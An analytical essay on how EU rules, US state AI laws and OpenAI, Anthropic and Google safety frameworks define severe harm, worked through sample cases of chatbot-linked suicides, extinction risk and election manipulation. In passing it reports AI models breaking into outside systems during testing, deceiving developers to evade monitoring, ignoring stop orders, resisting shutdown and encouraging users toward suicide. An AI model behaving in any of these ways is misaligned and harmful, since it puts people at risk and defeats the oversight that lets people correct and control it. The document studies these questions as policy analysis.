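An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so its provider would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 5 would apply only if the sample chatbot used manipulative techniques or exploited a vulnerability such as a user's age or disability, and giving bad advice to someone in distress might not count as either.

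The company would still have to report the deaths if it also developed the underlying model and that model was advanced enough to count as posing systemic risk. Under the Code, it must send the AI Office an initial report within ten days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in a death. With 60 deaths a year, it would send more than one report a week, unless several similar deaths occurred close enough together to share a report. Each report would describe the victim and the chain of events. It is difficult to decide when a conversation has "indirectly" led to a suicide. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover the reports that providers of these models must make.

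It is much less clear that the company must treat the 60 deaths as a systemic risk. It may have to, because public mental health is among the Code's examples, the risk grows with the number of users, and death is irreversible. But if older and weaker chatbots contribute to deaths at a similar rate, the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and so does not meet the definition. The company could then report every death and still leave the danger out of its systemic risk assessment. It would at least have to reconsider the question, because the Code requires providers to consider serious incidents when they list possible risks.

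## US state laws on frontier AI: fifty people in a single incident

The EU's Code of Practice would require the maker of an advanced model to report the sample chatbot's 60 deaths, but the main American laws on such models probably would not. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a danger to more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

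### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53 covers companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law does not stop them from releasing a dangerous model. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a company must look for and describe in public.

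California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm, but it sets no probability threshold. HSE, the British safety regulator, attached a frequency to its 50-death criterion for hazardous plants, but a company in California must decide for itself whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material.

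The harm must include more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty-one serious injuries therefore count the same as 51 deaths. The theft of $1.1 billion from one bank could qualify even if nobody was hurt, while an attack that killed exactly 50 people would not. US agencies will spend about $13 million to prevent one death. At that rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 77 deaths, so the two thresholds are of similar size.

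The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

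These behaviours are on the list because experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. For the same reason, the law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the deaths must come from a single incident. That phrase comes directly after the property damage, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the damage and that deaths can be added up across events. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September 2025 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, instead lists deaths and property damage separately and applies the single-incident condition to both. This reading makes more sense, because the three behaviours are attached to the same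 phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the behaviours wouldn't either, and a company would have to assess almost any way in which its model might contribute to 51 deaths.

### From 100 people to 50

The threshold for people was twice as high in the earlier versions, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same.

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Events that count together |
|---|---|---|
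| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | No single-incident condition |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | A single incident |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | More than 50 | A single incident |
| SB 315 as enacted, July 2026 | More than 50 | A single incident |

Legislators have said little about why they chose these numbers. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", which explains why it was high but not why it was 100. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, where he got the number, and said it seemed like a lot. Wiener's communications director later recalled, "We had to pick a number", according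 to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

The reduction to 50 is no better explained. When the newspaper asked Wiener's office why the late amendments were made, a spokesperson said it was unable to answer. The newspaper dates the change to 5 September, but the California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) already gives 50 for the version of 2 September. HSE, by contrast, could trace its own figure of 50 to the decision on Canvey Island.

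Halving the threshold to fifty people widened the law, but another edit narrowed it. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final text covers only a "single incident". The committee's September summary says that various definitions were narrowed but gives no reason for this deletion.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. But it also put more limits on a developer's responsibility when another person had used the model to do the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck's updated comparison describes the two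 laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

The Illinois bill text on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page uses the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

California has no regular procedure for reconsidering the fifty-person threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the threshold.

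### Why the chatbot's deaths never count

The sample chatbot contributes to 60 deaths a year, so the total passes 50 after about ten months. But because each death is a separate incident, the chatbot would not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws even if it contributed to 6,000 deaths a year.

Under the July draft, a company's decision to keep a dangerous chatbot on the market might have counted as a course of conduct, and the deaths would then have passed the old threshold of 100 after about 20 months. But the deaths would also have had to involve one of the listed behaviours, and bad advice to a suicidal user is not clearly on the list in either version. In CalMatters' transcript of a hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener described models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called this "catastrophic for that family"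 but said it "may or may not" fit the bill's definitions. It almost certainly does not fit the definitions in the final version.

The single-incident condition also affects deliberate attacks. Suppose six unrelated people use the same model to make chemical weapons, and each kills 40 people. The total is 240 deaths, but no single attack passes the threshold, whereas one attack with 51 deaths would. After the second or third attack, the company could hardly call a larger one unforeseeable, so it might have to assess that risk anyway. The same problem arises with financial losses. Malware that cost 1,000 firms $2 million each would probably count as one incident. If a model instead carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million, the total loss would be the same, but no incident would come close to $1 billion. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so much depends on how broadly companies and courts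 interpret it.

Above the threshold, the law doesn't distinguish risks by size, so an attack that kills 51 people and a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion are both catastrophic risks. A company may set several tiers of severity in its own framework but doesn't have to. Treating the two alike would be a serious flaw in a law that limited risk, because both would have the same limit. It matters less in a disclosure law, because the company has to describe both dangers anyway, but a company can't tell from the definition which to reduce first.

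Of the remaining sample harms, the law could cover only extinction, and only if the company considers the risk material and it would come about through one of the three behaviours. The benefits tool wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year but doesn't kill or injure them, and CalMatters (2025) points out that the law doesn't cover systems that governments use to score people for services or fraud. The turbines' pollution is not something a model does. The election campaign causes no injuries or property damage.

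### When one injury is enough

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is harm that results when a catastrophic risk occurs, so the threshold of more than 50 people applies again. Two other kinds need only one victim. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes "death or bodily injury". The same condition applies if someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. A fourth kind needs no victim. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

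For example, if a model that runs laboratory equipment ignores an order to stop and a technician breaks a finger, the developer has to file a report. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the developer probably doesn't have to. The law doesn't define loss of control, but the phrase more naturally describes a system that people cannot direct or shut down. The family's lawyers could still argue that a chatbot that disregards its safety training is out of its developer's control.

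One injury matters in these cases mainly because it may be an early sign of something much larger. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says governments need incident reports so that they can step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe.

Given that purpose, one of the late amendments was a mistake. The July draft required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but they now have to report it only if somebody has died or been hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that thieves with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. A warning would be most useful before they use the model, when nobody has been hurt yet. New York's first version required developers to report such thefts if there was clear evidence of increased risk, but the signed act uses California's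 definition.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will instead publish a yearly summary that leaves out company names.

### Suicides and chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people.

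The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of these people suicidal. Someone already in danger may turn to a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night, and some users may have been safer after the conversation. The estimate counts conversations, not deaths, and does not compare users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the number is uncertain. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many users at risk, whatever effect it has on them.

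Death statistics probably couldn't show the sample chatbot's part in the deaths either. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so around 9,000 of the chatbot's 100 million users would kill themselves every year even if it had no influence on anybody. If its 60 deaths were all suicides, they would raise that total by less than 1 per cent, and the total typically varies by about 95 through chance alone. To find out what the chatbot contributed, an assessor has to read the conversations of the people who died.

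Several families have asked courts to do this. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The allegations are detailed, but they are one side's account, and the Character.AI settlements did not resolve whether a chatbot had legally caused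 a death.

### A law for the individual user

Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whatever the size of the model or the company. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for preventing these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break.

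The harmed unit in SB 243 is the individual user, and the law sets no minimum number of victims. Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the rules can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum partly addresses Smuha's point that many harms are too small to justify a lawsuit. But the injured person still has to show that a violation caused the injury, and an operator can contribute to deaths even if it follows its protocol.

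From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, or only that the chatbot has become better at detecting them. Operators don't have to report how many users died. The sample chatbot's 60 deaths could lead to 60 separate lawsuits under SB 243 and no reports under SB 53, and neither law would require anyone to count the deaths.

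### For and against a narrow catastrophe law

The best argument for a separate law on catastrophes is that the usual remedies come too late. A company that contributes to one death can compensate the family and change its product, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or to learn from the mistake. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, makes a similar case in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, calling for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

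There was also a political reason to keep the law narrow. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 mainly required transparency about dangers that the largest companies had already promised to manage. It passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. A bill that also covered suicides, discrimination and elections would have needed different rules for each and would probably have faced more opposition.

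The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The group opposed the bill outright and did not seek a broader one. Its criticism is weaker than it sounds, because waiting for a demonstrated catastrophe would defeat the law's purpose. Still, the law's requirements mostly concern harms that have not happened, and none concern the deaths over which families are already suing.

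When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness, though its review of definitions could correct it.

The law's maximum fine of $1 million is for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow a framework. The San Francisco Public Press criticizes the law by dividing that fine by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. This criticism is mistaken because the fine doesn't put a price on the deaths, and bereaved families can still sue for damages.

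The case for a law about catastrophes is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving deaths in smaller incidents uncounted. California could keep its definition of catastrophic risk and add a separate duty to report any death in which a model was credibly involved, much as the EU's Code does for the most advanced models. Companies would sometimes have to report deaths their chatbots did nothing to cause, and those reports would need careful handling to protect the families. But the state could then total the deaths each year and compare chatbots.

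## Company safety frameworks: what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count as severe

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote a framework for catastrophic risks before SB 53 or any other law required one. In these frameworks, the companies explain how they test new models for dangerous abilities and when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Which abilities they look for depends on how much harm they regard as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths, Anthropic's is closer to the collapse of global order, and Google has not given a number.

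### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The definition sets no time limit and, unlike the state laws, does not require the deaths to come from a single incident.

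If "thousands" means at least 2,000, this threshold is about 40 times as high as the state laws' for deaths and at least 200 times as high for money. The definition's death and money thresholds also aren't equivalent to each other. At the $13 million that US agencies will spend to prevent one death, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $26 billion, so an attack that only destroys wealth has to do nearly eight times as much harm to count as severe ($200 billion, or the equivalent of about 15,000 deaths).

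OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI took these figures from California's SB 53, although its summary leaves out the serious injuries that the law also counts. The document serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that OpenAI must publish under the EU's Code of Practice. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

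OpenAI keeps both documents because it cannot change a legal definition but wants to be free to revise its own policy as its methods develop. Unlike the legal duties, its own policy also doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. Keeping both may also benefit the company because California can fine a developer for not following its published framework, so a promise that OpenAI makes only in the older document is probably harder to enforce.

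OpenAI's tests have changed less than its threshold for severe harm. In the older framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses almost the same words for Tier 2 of the new one. The new top tier for cyberattacks likewise repeats the older framework's "Critical" level. The same test result can therefore stand for a risk of 51 deaths in the new framework and of thousands in the older one. The new framework does add harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own policy in 2025, and makes loss of control a separate category. The EU's Code makes both categories compulsory.

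OpenAI has said that it will revise the older framework. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company also found that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced stricter monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said the framework would "evolve". But it was still using the existing definition of Critical as it prepared to release Astra, so the April 2025 definition of severe harm appears to still be in force.

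The break-in fell far short of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It still mattered under the framework because OpenAI acts on what a model can do, before severe harm occurs. The definition of severe harm determines which abilities OpenAI watches.

### Anthropic's COVID-19 yardstick and Google's missing number

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines catastrophic risks as those with the worst potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic declines to adopt any legal definition and addresses SB 53's in a separate compliance document. Like OpenAI, it therefore sets a higher threshold for catastrophic risk than the law does. Its definition can include a global societal harm, such as a breakdown of international payments, even if nobody can say how many people died as a result.

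Anthropic gives a benchmark for severity in only one of its thresholds, the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. The weapons must be able to cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is 7,500 times OpenAI's minimum. But "consequences" presumably includes closed schools and lost incomes, so a weapon that killed fewer people but shut down as many countries might also qualify. For known weapons, Anthropic refers only to "catastrophic damages".

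Two other thresholds in the policy don't depend on counting victims. One covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic would have to deal with that risk before anyone was harmed. The other covers AI that could do the work of large research teams, because rapid progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries.

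Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm. Google has defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The glossary explains both terms by the severity of the harm but doesn't define severity. Neither the glossary nor the main text contains a number of deaths or dollars, so a reader can't tell where severe harm begins.

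Leaving the number out has some merit. OpenAI can't calculate whether a novice with a chatbot would kill 900 people or 2,000, so its figure is more precise than its evidence. But a rough figure would let outsiders object that Google had put a danger in the wrong category. That is difficult when the categories have no stated boundary.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the closest attention to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, each of which favours some harmed units over others.

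| Criterion | What it requires | Who benefits | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to severe harm | People whom a single attack could kill | Societal harm with many causes, such as declining trust in courts |
| Measurable | A test of capability that closely tracks the harm | Potential victims of weapons and cyberattacks | Harm to groups that depends on how an organisation uses a model |
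| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large populations and humanity | Harm to single persons, neighbourhoods and small communities |
| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 could not produce at the same scale or cost, or for the same attacker | People facing a new kind of threat | Familiar harms, such as discrimination and pollution |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can repair | Humanity and future generations | Slow damage to a society, and losses that money can restore |

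The severity criterion disadvantages small communities most. All 300 residents of a village, or all 1,500 speakers of a language, could die without the toll reaching 2,000. A much larger population would meet the criterion after losing a tiny fraction of its members. Counting deaths gives each person equal weight but gives no weight to the loss of the community itself.

Even a huge harm can fail the test of measurability. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its Tracked Categories to its Research Categories, which cover risks it is still working out how to assess. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the danger on its own.

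If a lower cost is enough to make a harm "net new", many familiar harms will qualify once AI makes them cheap. Fraudsters could deceive pensioners long before 2021, but perhaps not a million at once for a cost of a few dollars each. OpenAI doesn't explain how large the drop in cost must be.

OpenAI also has some discretion over what counts as a path to severe harm. It tracks AI self-improvement, which kills nobody directly, because very rapid progress could leave people unable to recognise new risks or keep control of the system. That is a good reason, but it could also apply to a capability that weakened courts or elections and so left a society less able to deal with later dangers.

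### Sixty deaths, 5,000 deaths and extinction

The table shows how the companies' documents apply to three cases: the sample chatbot's 60 separate deaths a year, a version of the chatbot that contributes to 5,000 deaths a year, and the 1 in 10,000 yearly extinction risk.

| Document | 60 deaths a year | 5,000 deaths a year | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Below the bar | Above the bar, but may fail other criteria | Above the bar |
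| OpenAI, legal document | No single incident | No single incident | Above the bar, if the risk is "material" |
| Anthropic | Below the bar | Almost certainly below | Named in the definition |
| Google | No matching risk area | No matching risk area | Severe on any reading |

At 60 deaths a year, the chatbot would take more than 33 years to cause 2,000 deaths, but at 5,000 a year it would take less than five months. At the higher rate, the deaths could count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which does not require them to result from a single incident. They would also be easier to detect, because 5,000 additional suicides would increase the roughly 9,000 expected among users anyway by more than half. A researcher who could match users with death records would be unlikely to miss the increase.

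Even with the larger number, it is unclear whether OpenAI would track the risk. Families' lawsuits already describe a plausible causal path, and a company can test how a model responds to users in distress. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had already talked with hundreds of millions of people by 2021, so the harm is net new only if today's models contribute to deaths on a scale that older chatbots could not. The last criterion is the hardest to apply, and OpenAI could reasonably read it either way. Each death is irreversible, but the deaths accumulate over many separate conversations, and the company could prevent most of the later ones by changing the product. If OpenAI counted the total as one outcome that can still be stopped, even 5,000 deaths a year would stay outside its Tracked Categories.

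The increase would probably not change the assessment under Anthropic's definition. Five thousand deaths a year would be a terrible record for a consumer product, but they would add less than 1 per cent to the world's suicides and would not destabilise any global system. The words "such as" in the definition leave some room for other harms of similar gravity.

In Google's framework, a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm can include small risks added up across millions of users, so 5,000 scattered deaths could in principle be severe. However, Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which somebody exploits the model to hurt others. When a chatbot gives bad advice to a lonely user, nobody is exploiting it in this way, so the category may not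 cover the harm. Google says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk, so it could add one for this kind of harm.

The result is different under the British limits on individual risk. With 5,000 deaths, each user's average risk is 1 in 20,000 a year. This moves the chatbot into the middle band, where the company would have to look for reasonable precautions.

The extinction risk exceeds every numerical threshold and fits Anthropic's definition best. But each company would still have to identify how its models could cause extinction, for example through an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control. The companies also don't publish a maximum acceptable probability. A 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a billion chance of extinction are both risks of severe harm, and readers can't tell from the documents which would stop a release. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently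 minimize" the risk. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

### The developer's share and the world's total

A developer can assess the total risk to the world from everyone's AI, or only the risk its own model adds. The people at risk are the same in both cases, but the results can be very different.

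All three companies use fixed baselines to decide whether a model has certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from a model in making a weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic compares what a team could do to develop new weapons using the model with what it could do using the best AI of 2023. Google compares misuse of a model with the misuse possible in a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a company from approving a series of models because each is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

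The baseline can change at the next stage, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another company's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Google applies this argument to misuse but doesn't list it among the reasons for releasing a model that might act against human wishes. The distinction makes sense because an attacker can switch to another company's model, whereas one company's unreliable model doesn't make another's any safer. Google may, however, compare itself with competitors for both kinds of risk when protecting a model against theft.

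OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition limits a race to the bottom, but how far other companies can lower their safeguards still depends on the least careful company.

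In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels, regardless of what competitors did. Its new policy, adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic expects to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

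Anthropic justifies the change by the risk to the world as a whole. If it stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The total risk could then be higher than if Anthropic had carried on. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

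This argument could be correct, and it shows that counting the whole world's risk doesn't automatically lead to stricter rules for each company. But it assumes that the company that pauses is safer than those that continue, and every developer is inclined to believe this about itself. It also applies mainly to long delays. In August 2026 OpenAI reported pausing part of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, so a developer can slow down briefly without waiting for the rest of the industry.

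The main objection to judging only the added risk is that every developer can call its share small. Suppose ten companies sell models that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year as long as at least one model is available. If a single company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance stays the same. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. The ten reported risks add up to zero, although the attack could not happen if all ten models were withdrawn.

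For accidents, the risks added by each model do sum to nearly the total. If each of the ten models has its own 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, the total risk is again almost 1 in 100, but withdrawing one model now removes about a tenth of it. Comparison with competitors is therefore most misleading for misuse, where Google relies on it most.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On that view, none of the ten companies can excuse itself by saying that its own act makes no difference. They could still reply that a lone withdrawal would protect nobody, and that they owe it to the public to press for a rule that binds all ten.

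Anthropic has partly met the objection by committing to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks others have already caused. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and defends a decision partly by comparison with competitors, it must describe those competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part, the risk report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

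Anthropic also returns to a stricter standard in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. The difficult case falls between these two, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

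These rules make it harder to hide a high total risk behind a small share of it, but Anthropic itself decides whether the total is high and how much the comparison mattered. A developer needs to know the added risk to work out what its own decision will change, and the total risk to know whether the world is in danger. Nobody can expect ten competitors to manage the total by each looking after a tenth of it. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

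### What covers the smaller harms

All three companies have other policies for harms that their frameworks don't count as severe. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society. Google refers to its AI Principles and its wider safety practices. OpenAI describes a larger "safety stack" that includes the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), investigations of misuse, and studies of bias and users' emotional well-being. The chatbot's 60 deaths would fall under these policies, as would the wrongful refusals if a benefits agency built its tool on one of the companies' models.

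OpenAI also has an incident response plan that covers more than the catastrophes defined in state law. If the EU's reporting rules applied to its model, 5,000 deaths a year would require nearly 14 reports a day unless OpenAI could group similar deaths. The same deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk in the document that describes the plan.

A company can make progress on everyday harms without setting a limit for them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles high-risk conversations more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and applies restrictions for users under 18 more consistently. This compares the model with an earlier product, much as a developer might compare its risk with a competitor's. If a new version of the sample chatbot cut deaths from 5,000 a year to 4,000, it would be safer by that measure even though 4,000 people would still die each year.

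## Election manipulation: harm to a society with no injured person

The sample campaign changes who governs a country without killing anyone, and the 25,000 voters who switch sides may be content with their choice. Companies that define severe harm by deaths or financial losses have struggled to classify election manipulation. OpenAI dropped it from its safety framework in April 2025, Google added it to its own framework five months later, and in 2026 OpenAI listed it again in a document for regulators.

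### Tracked, dropped and listed again

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. A "medium" model was about as convincing as typical human writing, while a "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Because the scale measured ability, OpenAI could grade the risk without counting victims. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium when the company removed the persuasion category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

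OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It believed that many of the problems with AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and it said that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria for a framework about severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

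The first reason concerns who should respond, not how bad the harm is. A pandemic also needs a society-wide response, yet OpenAI still tracks biological weapons. The second reason follows almost automatically from the choice of harmed unit. If severe harm includes only casualties and economic damage, a stolen election will rarely qualify, however much it matters to citizens.

Experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approach it. An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research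 Category, as it had with nuclear weapons.

The anonymous researcher was partly right. Developers can measure how persuasive a model is before they release it, and several large experiments have done so. But they can't learn from such a test whether a customer will use the model to deceive voters or to raise money for a children's charity.

In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced Google's new capability level for harmful manipulation (*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the framework, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it, enough to raise the expected amount of severe harm. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company's tests include studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting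 shutdown*).

This wording can cover an election because it doesn't require deaths. But Google doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or say how much change counts as substantial. In April 2026 Google still called the level exploratory, and none of the lower levels it added that month covers manipulation.

OpenAI's May 2026 document lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, because the EU's Code of Practice requires it. For its other three risks, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for OpenAI's own services, since a campaign run from a few hundred accounts leaves traces, but it does nothing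 about campaigns run on someone else's model.

### Looking for a scale without victims

An assessor could try to apply a dollar threshold to the election by using the cost of holding it again. Suppose 5 million people vote in the sample contest and a new election costs $20 per voter, for a total of $100 million. That is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws and at most one two-thousandth of OpenAI's. But this figure measures the cost of things like ballot papers and polling stations, and a stolen election does no less harm in a country that spends less on them.

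Counting switched votes looks more promising, but an assessor can't identify the harm from the count alone. If a candidate's volunteers openly persuade 25,000 people to switch their votes, they have taken part in democracy without damaging it. The sample campaign is harmful only if it does something more, such as lying to voters or hiding who is paying for the messages. An assessor therefore needs to consider both how much the campaign changed the vote and whether its methods were legitimate.

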